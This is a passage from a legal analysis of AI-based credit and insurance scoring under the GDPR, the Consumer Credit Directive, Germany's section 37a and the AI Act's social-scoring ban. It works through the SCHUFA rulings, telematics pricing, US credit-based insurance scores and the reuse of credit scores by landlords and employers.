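In the second case, C-203/22, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" and had not given it. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

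The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The law firm CMS points out that the explanation must be good enough for people to use their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or authority examines the material in closed proceedings if an explanation would reveal trade secrets.

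After this ruling, someone turned down because of an automated score should be able to learn, for example, that an unpaid bill from 2022 counted heavily against them and a recent loan application slightly. If they had in fact paid the bill, they would know to dispute that record.

SCHUFA told people much less than this. According to Blasek (2025), people who asked received general information, a rough account of the method (such as the words "logistic regression") and their scores, but were not told which entries counted or how much. In one example, the person had a base score of 99.62% and separate scores for different industries, including 9955 for banks and 9988 for online and mail-order shops.

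The German civil courts also largely carried on as before, as Janal (2026) complains in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* ("The principle of ineffectiveness in German Schufa case law"). Janal wanted the judges to reconsider credit scoring more fundamentally and to look at France, where private bureaus may not collect data on consumers at all.

### Proving that the score mattered

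The 2023 ruling left people with a problem of proof, because only the bank knew how strongly it had relied on the score. In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg put the burden of proof on the person scored (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). It did not require the bureau to help, because the bureau could not see how the bank made its decisions either. Under this approach most people would lose without anyone examining their score.

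On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought against the credit agency SCHUFA. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with their stored data and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the tables in these letters also contained probabilities of payment and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these assessments. The higher regional court in Dresden had largely agreed with them, but the Federal Court set its judgments aside and sent the cases back.

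SCHUFA celebrated the outcome, but the reasons are less favourable to it. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports three main points:

- When its score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must explain the rating it gave to each type of data and the relative weight of those ratings.
- SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret.
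- Six higher regional courts had demanded too much proof from consumers.

The court also introduced a presumption that if a bank refuses a contract shortly after SCHUFA sends it a score, the score caused the refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this presumption to lightning and thunder. The applicant needs only the two dates, which are in SCHUFA's letter and the bank's.

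Hubrig objects that people get a detailed explanation only after they have suffered a disadvantage. Under this ruling, someone who wants to check their score before looking for a flat or a mortgage cannot demand an explanation. The court even doubted whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the base score. SCHUFA calculates that score only for consumers themselves, so no bank has ever refused anyone because of it.

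The objection is a good one, but a new German law may partly answer it. Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act has required anyone who produces such scores to disclose on request the data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential criteria, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. A person can request this without having been refused credit. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has also been moving to a new score with twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent, though Hubrig doubts this.

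### Why ordinary credit scoring is lawful

The Act's definition of a social score covers almost any AI-based score about a person, including credit scores. Genicot points out that these evaluate people by characteristics such as income, age, family situation and consumer habits. Refusing someone a loan is also clearly worse treatment.

Ordinary credit scoring stays lawful because it does not meet either of the ban's conditions on consequences. A missed instalment and its consequence both concern borrowing, so the contexts are related. Refusing a loan to someone likely to default, or charging them more for it, has a legitimate aim and is usually in proportion to the risk. Refusal can also protect the applicant from a debt they cannot repay. The score serves one specific purpose, in line with Recital 31, and a sector law governs what information it may use.

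The two credit examples in the Commission's guidelines differ mainly in their data. The lender in the lawful example uses financial data, while the agency in the prohibited one uses data unrelated to borrowing. If the agency used the lender's data instead, its score would probably be lawful too, even with the same threshold and number of refusals.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The sector law for most consumer loans is the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225. According to the Austrian parliament (Parlament Österreich), member states had to write it into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. It now covers loans under €200 and many "buy now, pay later" purchases. The German financial services research institute iff (2026) considers the inclusion of loans under €200 the most important change.

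Under Article 18(3), which Górski (2026) quotes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, lenders must assess creditworthiness using "relevant and accurate information" about the consumer's income, spending and other financial circumstances. Lenders may use only what they need, in proportion to the type, length, size and risks of the loan. A lender can therefore ask more questions about a €30,000 car loan than about a €150 pair of headphones bought in three instalments. Lenders may not use social networks as a source, or the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

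If the lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) of the directive gives the consumer a right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski concludes that people refused a loan must rely on the directive instead.

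Germany implemented the directive late. The Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* on 17 April 2026, and most of it took effect on 20 November. Lenders may now grant an ordinary consumer loan only if the customer is likely to be able to repay it. They must also count existing "buy now, pay later" debts, since many small purchases can add up to more than the customer can repay.

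### The German list of excluded data

The same act added section 37a, which goes further than the directive. It lets companies use scores in fully automated decisions about contracts, which Article 22 would otherwise mostly prohibit. The scores may not use special categories of personal data or a person's name, age, sex, address, social network activity, or payments into and out of their bank accounts. They also may not concern children. The data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method, and nobody may use the score for another purpose.

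The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by its legal affairs committee, explains the choices. The committee saw a risk of discrimination in the use of age, sex, names and social networks. It excluded account payments because they reveal so much about how a person lives. The old law had allowed the use of addresses as long as a score did not depend on them alone, a restriction the committee thought too easy to evade. A bureau could have based a score almost entirely on someone's street and added one minor fact.

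A credit bureau that wants to use section 37a has to leave age, sex and addresses out of its scores. The court judgments of October 2026 list date of birth, gender and, in some cases, address data among what SCHUFA held in 2023, although the parties dispute how much each type influenced the scores.

People can also contest a decision that used a score and have a human decide instead. The committee expects about 20,000 challenges a year, assuming that about 5% of eight million requests for information show something other than a clean record and that about 5% of those people object. It allows 15 minutes for each case, which is enough time for an employee to check whether a debt was unpaid, but hardly enough to reconsider whether the model treats people like the applicant fairly.

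The opposition party AfD argued that the list would achieve little because the GDPR also allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, and applicants who want better terms would consent to the use of the excluded data. The committee's report confirms that the GDPR's other exceptions still apply. For consumer loans, however, the directive's own exclusions apply regardless of section 37a, so consent should not let a lender use someone's social media posts or health records. Age and address are less well protected because the directive does not exclude them by name.

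### The complaint about overlapping rules

A German lender that uses AI to score applicants must now comply with the GDPR, section 37a, the rules implementing the directive, and the AI Act's ban. From December 2027 the Act's high-risk duties will apply too. In *Unfit for purpose?*, Arnal (2025) argues that the GDPR and the AI Act impose overlapping and sometimes conflicting requirements on financial institutions. Since the 2023 ruling, lenders can no longer rely comfortably on consent or on the claim that a score is necessary for the contract, so Arnal recommends a specific legal basis for credit scoring.

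Section 37a is such a basis, but industry has criticized it. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital companies, said that the draft failed to create legal certainty and that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established fraud checks. The committee's report answers part of this by stating that other anti-fraud measures, such as automatic address matching in online shops, fall outside the section. The credit bureau CRIF said that parts of the draft violated EU law, according to *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024) in the German parliament's Lobbyregister.

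Germany's exclusions of age, address and account payments go beyond the directive's, which could cause difficulty. The directive harmonises the law fully, so member states may not adopt diverging rules in the areas it covers, according to an explanation published by Parlament Österreich. The committee instead based section 37a on the GDPR, which lets national laws authorise automated decisions if they include suitable safeguards. That is a reasonable argument, but the courts have not tested it yet.

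The directive requires lenders to look at income and expenses, for which bank statements are the obvious evidence, but section 37a bars account payments from influencing the score. The committee says that special legal duties to consider income are unaffected. A lender can presumably, if awkwardly, use statements to check whether the applicant can afford the instalments and a separate score to estimate whether they will pay.

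Arnal's other complaint, that it is unclear what counts as an AI system, is stronger. The Commission's guidelines don't settle whether logistic regression qualifies, so a lender that uses it cannot tell whether the ban and the high-risk duties apply. The GDPR and the directive apply whether or not a score comes from AI.

### Alternative data

Alternative data are facts about applicants that credit files do not normally contain. Genicot mentions the time of day someone applies online, how long they spend reading the terms and conditions, who is in their phone contacts, and their activity on social networks. Some lenders also use psychometric tests, questionnaires that measure personality or attitudes.

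The best argument for using such data concerns people with no credit history, such as young adults and recent immigrants. LenddoEFL, a company that sells psychometric credit tests, presents them as an alternative for these applicants. The company has a financial interest in this claim, and the economists who described the value of the tests in a 2013 book worked for it, but the reasoning is sound.

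Suppose 1,000 people without a credit history apply for loans, and 16% of them would default. The lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 15%. It has no information to tell the applicants apart, so it refuses all of them, including the 840 who would have repaid. Now suppose a test divides them into two equal groups, with default rates of 8% and 24%. The lender can accept the first group, and 460 of them repay their loans. It still refuses the other 500, although 380 of them would have repaid.

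The same test would matter much less for people with a long, clean record. If an applicant's risk is 3% before the test, a bad result of the same strength raises it to about 5%, and they still get the loan. Both the gain from alternative data and the harm from an irrelevant variable are therefore likely to be largest for people with no record or a borderline one.

Alternative data can also reveal more than the lender needs to know. Genicot cites a 2013 study in which researchers used Facebook likes to predict people's personality, intelligence and sexual orientation. A lender that never asked about sexual orientation could still use it, because a model can infer it from applicants' Facebook likes. Górski similarly argues that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race and gender.

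The next table compares how the rules treat different kinds of data. Its last column gives the condition of the AI Act's ban that a loan refusal based on that data would most likely meet.

| Data | Consumer Credit Directive | German section 37a | Condition of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed loan payments | Relevant | Allowed, with limits on which debts count | Neither |
| Bank account payments | Usable as evidence of income and expenses | Not allowed in the score | Neither, if the lender uses only income and expenses |
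| Social network activity | Excluded by name | Excluded by name | Unrelated context |
| Phone contacts | Not a financial circumstance | Not listed | Unrelated context |
| Psychometric test | Not a financial circumstance | Not listed, unless it reveals health or another special category | Unjustified treatment |
| Hour of application | Not a financial circumstance | Not listed | Unjustified treatment |

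Phone contacts are the clearest case for exclusion among the data that neither law names. People build up their contacts in their private lives, and a friend's unpaid debts are not the applicant's behaviour. Genicot asks whether it can be proportionate to deny someone credit because they are connected to bad borrowers, and it is hard to see how it could be.

Whether the ban covers a psychometric test is less clear, because the applicant takes it as part of the loan application. The lender can argue that the data come from the context of credit, so the first condition does not apply. But the ban's definition includes personality characteristics, and a lender would have to justify refusing someone a loan because they described themselves as impulsive. Their income and past payments would be better evidence of whether they can repay.

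### When the hour of application decides

Suppose a lender uses machine learning to build a score from log-odds of default. A higher total means a higher risk, the reverse of the earlier loan example, which used the odds of repayment. A total of *x* converts to a probability of default of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Every applicant starts at −3.0, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 15%.

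| Applicant | Log-odds | Probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, applies in the daytime | −3.0 | 5% | Loan |
| No missed payment, applies after midnight | −3.0 + 0.5 = −2.5 | 8% | Loan |
| One missed payment, applies in the daytime | −3.0 + 1.1 = −1.9 | 13% | Loan |
| One missed payment, applies after midnight | −3.0 + 1.1 + 0.5 = −1.4 | 20% | Refusal |

The hour of application determines the outcome only for people who have missed a payment, because everyone else gets the loan anyway. A nurse who missed one payment and applies after a late shift is refused, while a colleague with the same record who applies at lunchtime gets the loan.

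If 1,000 of 10,000 applicants have missed a payment, and 80 of those 1,000 apply after midnight, the lender refuses 80 people because of when they applied. If the model is accurate, 16 of the 80 would have defaulted and 64 would have repaid.

The ban's first condition, which requires the data to come from an unrelated context, is hard to apply here. The data came from the loan application, so on a literal reading the contexts are the same. Genicot suggests that data only loosely related to creditworthiness might still count as unrelated, and points out that the Commission objected to a tax authority using data about people's internet connections. This reading is possible, but it treats an irrelevant fact as if it came from another context.

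The second condition fits better. Applying for a loan at night is not misconduct, so its gravity is zero, and a refusal is a serious consequence. Genicot expects that a bank would defend such a variable by arguing either that it is statistically valid or that it is only one of many in the model. Validity is not enough, because overdue library books could predict default too. The second defence would work for most applicants, but not for the 80 who would have got the loan if they had applied at noon.

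The directive weakens the lender's position because the hour of application is not information about the applicant's income, expenses or other financial circumstances. Section 37a would allow the variable, since it does not list it as excluded and requires only demonstrable relevance under a recognised statistical method. The directive would therefore bar a variable that the German rule allows, even though the German rule looks stricter. A breach of the directive does not automatically make a score prohibited social scoring, but it removes the lender's best justification.

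The nurse would discover the problem by using the right to an explanation. Górski describes two common kinds of technical explanation. One gives the weight of each factor. Here, the missed payment contributed 69% of the added risk points and the hour 31%. The other gives a change that would have altered the result, in this case applying before midnight. Both are accurate, and the second is very easy to understand, but the nurse would learn only to apply again at noon, not why the hour should matter. Górski argues that such explanations are not enough and that lenders should also have to give a legal justification for the decision.

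The lender could instead use the time of the application to prevent fraud. An application at three in the morning from an unfamiliar device may mean that someone has stolen a customer's identity, so the lender could ask for a second proof of identity. The nurse would then spend a few more minutes on the application and get the loan. The Commission allows fraud checks that use relevant data, and the German committee considers fraud prevention to be outside section 37a.

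## Insurance prices based on driving, bank and credit data

An insurer scores people to estimate their likely claims costs, then sets the price or refuses cover accordingly. The Consumer Credit Directive lists permitted data for credit, but EU law has no such list for insurance, so whether an insurer's AI system is lawful depends more on the ban's two conditions. The Commission's guidelines apply these conditions to two insurance practices, only one of which is lawful.

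A car insurer can lawfully use telematics, in which a device in the car records how the customer drives, and raise the premium if the customer speeds or otherwise drives unsafely. The Commission accepts this if the increase is in proportion to the risky driving. A life insurer engages in prohibited social scoring if it collects information about customers' spending and finances from a bank and an AI system uses it to recommend refusing some of them or charging them more.

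### Speeding and spending

The driving data come from the same car that the premium insures, and the customer has chosen a tariff that depends on driving and knows the device is there. People use their bank accounts to buy food and pay the rent, and few would expect a life insurer to study those payments. The Commission describes the bank's information as unrelated to eligibility for life insurance, which brings the practice under the ban's first condition.

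Driving data and spending data also differ in how they relate to the insured event. Speeding causes accidents, and the Commission justifies the higher premium by the extra risk that the driving creates. A customer who slows down becomes safer and should pay less. Spending may well help to predict when someone will die, since it reveals income and richer people tend to live longer, but switching to a cheaper supermarket does not make anyone die sooner.

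Some payments are more relevant to the insured risk than others. Smoking shortens lives, and life insurers commonly ask about it. An AI system could infer from payments at a tobacconist's that a customer smokes, but the customer may have been buying stamps, and the data would still come from the bank. The insurer can avoid both problems by asking the customer. Income can also matter, so an insurer can reasonably ask about it when someone who earns €30,000 a year wants €3 million of cover. The Commission does not discuss whether the insurer could check the answer against a bank statement that the customer supplies. The insurer probably could, if it used the statement for nothing else.

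### How large a surcharge can be

Suppose 5% of a car insurer's customers make a claim each year and the average claim costs €4,000. The expected cost per customer is 0.05 × €4,000, or €200 a year. Among customers whose devices record frequent speeding, 8% make a claim, so the expected cost is €320. A surcharge of €120 covers the difference exactly, while one of €600 is five times as large as the difference.

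| Case | Claims per year | Average claim | Expected cost | Cost above the average customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average customer | 5% | €4,000 | €200 | €0 |
| Frequent speeder | 8% | €4,000 | €320 | €120 |
| Frequent speeder, with more serious accidents | 8% | €5,500 | €440 | €240 |
| Rate needed to justify €600 | 20% | €4,000 | €800 | €600 |

The insurer could argue that fast drivers have worse accidents, but even if their average claim were €5,500, the extra cost would be only €240. Administrative costs and a profit margin might raise that figure, but not to nearly €600.

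The insurer also needs enough data to estimate the 8% claim rate reliably. If 160 of 2,000 observed speeders made a claim, the true rate probably lies between 6.8% and 9.2%, which puts the extra cost between about €70 and €170. If eight of 100 made a claim, the range is about 3% to 13%, and the insurer cannot yet tell whether speeders claim more often than other drivers.

The Commission gives no such formula. It requires an increase proportionate to the driver's "risky behaviour", which an authority could measure by cost or by fault. Speeding would justify an increase by either measure. Night driving can be more dangerous even for a careful driver, such as the nurse who applied for a loan after a late shift and also has to drive home. A small surcharge for the nurse would be proportionate if measured by cost, but not if measured by fault. Cost seems the more likely standard, since the Commission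 also accepts credit decisions that depend on income, which is not a matter of fault.

Insurers sometimes charge more for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* describes insurers varying premiums by how much they expect each customer to be willing to pay. Loyal customers and people with no time to compare offers then pay more. If the speeding customer pays a €600 surcharge because a model predicts that they will not switch insurers, €480 of it has no basis in their driving and would be very hard to justify under the ban's second condition. The Commission also points to a statement on differential pricing by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, and considers that some of the unfair practices the statement covers could come under the AI Act when AI makes them possible.

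### Credit history in American car insurance

Most US states let car insurers use a customer's credit history, which has no obvious connection with driving. Insurers there have used credit scores since the early 1990s to decide whom to cover and at what price. Companies build these scores much like loan scores, but to predict insurance claims instead of defaults. According to Monitaur, a software company, California, Massachusetts and Hawaii ban the practice in car insurance.

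The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the dispute over these scores in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings, mostly from hearings and regulators' meetings. At first, regulators doubted that credit history predicted claims. Insurers and scoring companies treated their models as trade secrets, so it took several years of statistical studies and private visits to persuade most regulators that the correlation was real.

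The scores also affect racial groups very differently. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported to Congress that more than a quarter of the African Americans in its sample had scores in the lowest tenth, and only 3% in the highest tenth. If scores had nothing to do with race, both figures would be about 10%. Defenders replied that the scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, and so were fair to use for all of them.

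### Why prediction did not settle the argument

US insurance law generally treats a price as fair if it matches the customer's expected cost, a principle known as actuarial fairness. Credit scores met that standard because they correlated with claims, but regulators and legislators of both parties kept asking why the scores worked. The industry thought the question unreasonable. An actuary told a Florida hearing in 2009 that past speeding tickets do not cause future accidents either, and that no rating factor would survive if insurers had to prove why it worked.

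Insurers suggested that people with poor credit make more claims because people who are careless with money are also careless with their cars. An insurance executive told a Michigan hearing in 2002 that people who fail to repay their debts are probably the ones who drive through red lights. Jay Bradford, then the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, said instead that people on low incomes have low deductibles, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves, and cannot afford repairs. They therefore claim for damage that richer drivers pay for out of pocket.

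Invented numbers can illustrate Bradford's explanation. Suppose a group of 1,000 richer drivers and a group of 1,000 poorer drivers each have 60 accidents a year, 20 of which cause only $600 of damage each. The richer drivers pay for those 20 repairs themselves and make 40 claims, while the poorer drivers make 60. The poorer drivers' claim rate is 50% higher, although both groups drive equally well.

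With a $250 deductible, the insurer pays $350 for each of the 20 additional claims, or $7 a year per poorer driver. If it instead priced those claims at the $4,000 average, it would charge each poorer driver an extra $80. A careful insurer would avoid that mistake, and actuarial fairness would then permit it to charge the $7.

The policymakers cared about the cause of a higher price even when the price was accurate. Kiviat found that they were fairly willing to let irresponsible people pay more, but much less willing to let people pay more for being poor. They also objected when scores penalised conduct they admired. A Michigan legislator described grandparents who had paid cash for everything and so had little credit history. Georgia's insurance commissioner asked why a lender's failure to report a figure should count against the borrower.

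Most states responded by restricting the scores. Legislators drafted a model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part. The law requires insurers to make exceptions for events such as serious illness, divorce, a death in the family or involuntary unemployment lasting at least three months. It also counts several mortgage enquiries within 30 days as one, because comparing lenders is sensible. The exceptions distinguish people who lost a job from people who ignored their bills, whom the scoring models had treated alike.

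Outright bans were much harder to pass, because people with good scores would lose their discounts. In 2006 polls suggested that Oregon's voters would approve a ban, but the insurance industry spent $5 million on messages in favour of credit scores, and public opinion turned against the ban. In 2025 Oregon's legislature considered a bill against the use of credit history, gender and marital status. Insurers again answered that these factors correlate with claims, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Should credit scores, gender and marital status play a role* (2025). *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers' use of credit scores* (Davidson, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Democrats in both houses of Congress were seeking more data on how home insurers set prices, including their use of credit scores.

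The public seems to judge prices in a similar way. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021) describes a nationally representative survey about the data that car insurers and lenders use, from credit scores to web browsing history. Respondents made strong moral distinctions between types of data, even when they were told that the data predicted claims or defaults.

Telematics met far less resistance. One explanation, from Kiviat's 2019 study, is that people tend to accept a prediction if they find its apparent cause morally acceptable and if it groups people in line with ordinary ideas of good and bad behaviour. Surcharges for speeding meet both conditions, while a life insurance premium based on bank spending meets neither. The Commission's two examples fit this account well, although the account came out of American hearings. Some regulators did worry that telematics would penalise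 night-shift workers by recording the time of day.

### Whether the EU ban covers credit history

In *Social Scoring Systems in the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a Spanish legal analysis, García Majado notes that insurers typically set premiums by credit history, driving record, age, gender and past claims. García Majado considers all of these part of the insurance context and concludes that the ban's first condition does not apply. The analysis comes from a talk given in late November 2024, about ten weeks before the Commission approved its guidelines.

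This reading is hard to reconcile with the bank example. If payment records from a credit bureau belong to the context of insurance, it is unclear why spending records from a bank do not. Industry habit is also a weak test, because any variable would count as related once enough insurers used it. For example, gender is on García Majado's list, but in 2011 the Court of Justice ruled against the exemption that had let EU insurers charge men and women different premiums.

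The distinction between credit data and bank data can be defended on the ground that credit data are less intrusive. Credit bureaus collect payment records so that companies can judge strangers, whereas a bank account records most of a person's daily life. A few missed payments also reveal much less than everything someone buys. But this does not connect an unpaid phone bill with a car accident. The link would have to be the insurers' theory about careless people, and García Majado rejects much the same theory when an employer uses credit scores to decide on promotions.

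An insurer could reasonably look at past payments in a customer's credit history before letting them pay an annual premium in monthly instalments, because the customer may stop paying. Using the same history to predict accidents is a different purpose, and section 37a rules out such reuse of a credit score in Germany.

Even if an authority accepted that credit history and car insurance are related, the insurer would still have to justify the surcharge. That is difficult if Bradford was right that the scores partly measure how much money people have. In discussing Article 5(1)(b), the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, the Commission separately warns that AI-based insurance pricing can exploit people's economic situation by charging poorer customers more.

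### Driving data sold without drivers' knowledge

The Commission's telematics example assumes that the customer signed up for a telematics tariff. Millions of General Motors (GM) customers in the United States instead signed up for Smart Driver, a programme that GM ran from 2016 to 2024 and presented as a way to drive more safely. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports the allegation that GM illegally sold the driving and location data of nearly 10.3 million people to third parties, including data brokers that passed the data on to insurers. Insurers based many drivers' rates partly on this data, according to *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice.

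GM had allegedly promised not to give insurers the data without the drivers' consent. Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, reports that GM had nevertheless signed contracts indicating that the brokers planned to supply it to insurers.

The resulting cases have had different outcomes:

- In January 2025 GM agreed with the FTC to stop giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) adds that for 20 years GM must obtain customers' consent before it collects, uses or discloses certain data from their cars.
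- In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, subject to court approval, and to delete most of the driving data it had kept unless customers consent, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026).
- In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia. It must also limit the driving data it collects and get drivers' express consent, as reported in Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026).
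- A nationwide private class action was still unresolved in November 2026. GM argues that its user terms allowed the sharing, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026).

GM made roughly $20 million nationwide from selling data to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General. The two state settlements total more than eleven times that amount. The brokers wanted the data for a driver rating they could sell to insurers. Californians did not pay higher premiums because of the sales, probably because the state forbids insurers to set rates by driving data. GM still had to answer for breaking California's rules on purpose limitation and on keeping data longer than necessary. In July 2026 the state's legislature was considering a bill to let insurers offer discounts for good driving, according to Insurance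 Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

A carmaker that did the same in the EU would almost certainly breach the GDPR. It is less clear whether the brokers' rating would also be prohibited social scoring. Hard braking is related to accident risk no matter where the insurer gets the record, and a small surcharge could be proportionate. But the drivers gave their data for safety advice, and the Commission considers people's reasonable expectations when judging whether contexts are related. It also expects companies to show an authority that they collected the data lawfully, which a company in GM's position could not do. The rating would be more likely to be prohibited if it used location data, because where someone worships or takes their children to school has no bearing on how they drive.

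### What supervisors ask of insurers

The AI Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, as García Majado notes, but not in car insurance. From 2 December 2027, insurers that use AI to price life or health cover will have to assess its impact on people's fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for such assessments that an expert prepared for the Commission's research department. The method rates the risk to each right separately on a four-level scale, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. It is advice for researchers seeking EU funding and does not bind insurers.

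Car insurers that use telematics have no such duty under the Act. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI is more relevant to them because it covers insurers' AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. In it, EIOPA explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, without adding new obligations. It expects insurers to treat customers fairly, check their data for bias, keep records, be able to explain results and have people oversee the system, and to do more where the risks are greater. An insurer that charged the €600 surcharge would therefore have to explain to its supervisor how it got from a record of speeding to that price. EIOPA does not list which data insurers may use, so the opinion leaves open whether they may use credit history.

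## Credit scores reused by landlords and employers

American car insurers build their own scores from credit records, but landlords and employers often use a score or report that a credit bureau compiled for lenders. Such a score may be lawful when a bank uses it. The legal question is whether it remains lawful when someone else uses it for another purpose.

The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas borrows a medical term for this practice in *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (2017). Doctors prescribe a drug off-label when they use it for a purpose that the US drug regulator has not approved. Rona-Tas calls the use of a credit rating off-label whenever it does not directly help a lender judge whether a borrower will pay. Off-label use is a matter of degree. Giving a children's medicine to adults with the same condition is a small departure from the approved use, while feeding antibiotics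 to healthy cattle to make them grow is a large one.

### Who asks for credit reports

Landlords in the United States can choose among several hundred tenant screening companies. According to Rona-Tas, their reports typically combine an applicant's previous addresses, criminal record, lawsuits (especially eviction cases) and credit report, and some companies add a single tenant score. In a 2009 survey of 433 American firms, 60% checked the credit history of at least some job candidates and 13% did so for every opening. Employers at first reasoned that people in financial trouble were more likely to steal, and later treated credit history as a general measure of conscientiousness.

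Genicot reports that landlords and employers in Canada and the United Kingdom also consult credit scores, and cites a Canadian legal scholar who compares a bad credit record to a court judgment given in the debtor's absence. The creditor tells the bureau what happened, and nobody hears the debtor's side before the record takes effect.

In Germany, landlords commonly ask applicants for a SCHUFA report before signing a lease. The applicant usually obtains the report and hands it over. German employers seldom ask for one, except for jobs that involve handling money.

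### One mistake, several refusals

Reusing credit data spreads mistakes because errors in a person's credit file enter a landlord's formula as well as a lender's, even if the landlord weights the data quite differently. Rona-Tas cites a 2012 Federal Trade Commission report in which 5% of consumers moved into a better risk category after the credit bureaus corrected their files.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people have files that wrongly make them look like bad risks, and that everyone applies for a loan, a flat and a job. If the bank, the landlord and the employer kept separate files with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes, only about one person would be wrongly marked down all three times. If they all used the same file, 500 people would be. The bank is barely affected, because it also has borrowers whose files are too favourable, but those errors don't help the people whose files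 wrongly count against them.

A bad score can also help cause the missed payment it predicts. Someone who has to pay a higher deposit, or who is out of work for longer, has less money for the next instalment, and missing it lowers the score again. Rona-Tas concedes that the evidence for this effect is much weaker than the evidence on errors. Karlan and Zinman (2009) assigned loan terms at random and found that higher interest and faster repayment made default more likely. That supports the effect for loans, but renting and hiring may work differently.

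Using credit scores to screen tenants and job applicants reinforces itself more strongly when the results go back into the credit file. Experian says it includes rent payments in its credit reports, and in 2007 Equifax paid $1.4 billion for a company with payroll data on about a third of American workers. If this reuse makes people with low scores poorer, it also makes the scores more accurate, so a landlord or employer cannot justify the reuse by accuracy alone.

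### How a lawful score becomes a social score

Genicot argues that whether a score is social depends on how someone uses it, not on the score itself, because the ban's definition fits practically any AI-based score. Bureaus sell scores to third parties, so the same SCHUFA score could be lawful at a bank and prohibited at a company that used it outside the context of credit, even if SCHUFA never intended that use.

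The argument follows the Court of Justice's reasoning on automated decisions, which treats a SCHUFA score as a decision only if the lender relies strongly on it. Genicot also points out that Article 5(1)(c) refers to a social score, not a social scoring system. A single score can therefore come under the ban even if the system that produced it is otherwise lawful. The European Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they cover AI systems "intended or used" for such evaluation.

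Genicot compares the context in which a bureau produced the score with the context in which the buyer uses it, but the Act's comparison starts from the context in which the data arose. This matters for scores made specially for landlords. TransUnion, for example, sells a tenant score built from its credit records. That score is not reused, but its data still come from borrowing, so the landlord has to show the same connection between borrowing and renting.

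### Paying a loan and doing a job

Suppose an employer uses an AI-based credit score to reject a warehouse worker who paid two car loan instalments late. The score evaluates the worker's behaviour over time, and being rejected is clearly worse treatment. The data come from borrowing and the consequence concerns employment, so whether this is prohibited social scoring depends on whether the two are connected.

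Employers link credit to work by arguing that debt tempts people to steal and that people who are careless with money are careless at work. Rona-Tas found the evidence that credit ratings predict job performance "weak or non-existent". In a research brief, Clifford and Shoag likewise write that earlier work suggests no correlation between low credit scores and employees' performance. An employer that rejects an applicant over a credit score would therefore probably be using the score in an unrelated context. It would also struggle to justify the rejection, because paying a bank late does not wrong the employer.

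A company hiring someone to manage its accounts has a better argument for using a credit score, since heavy debts might matter more where an employee could take money unnoticed. The Commission says that specific evaluations of employees are not prohibited in themselves. But a credit score mixes gambling debts with debts from illness or divorce, and the company would still have to show that the score is evidence of honesty.

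### Why the landlord is the harder case

Tenants pay rent each month from the same income they would use to repay a loan, and a tenant in arrears owes the landlord money much as a borrower owes the bank. A credit score is therefore obviously relevant to renting, whereas an employer has to invent a connection to the job.

The guidelines don't settle whether a record of unpaid bills is closely enough related to renting. In the Commission's example, a government rates its citizens partly on late bills, and the rating can make it harder to rent a flat. But that government also rates social interactions and online activity, and the Commission's illustration of unrelated contexts is social media activity affecting job opportunities. A landlord could therefore argue that the example doesn't rule out a score based only on unpaid bills.

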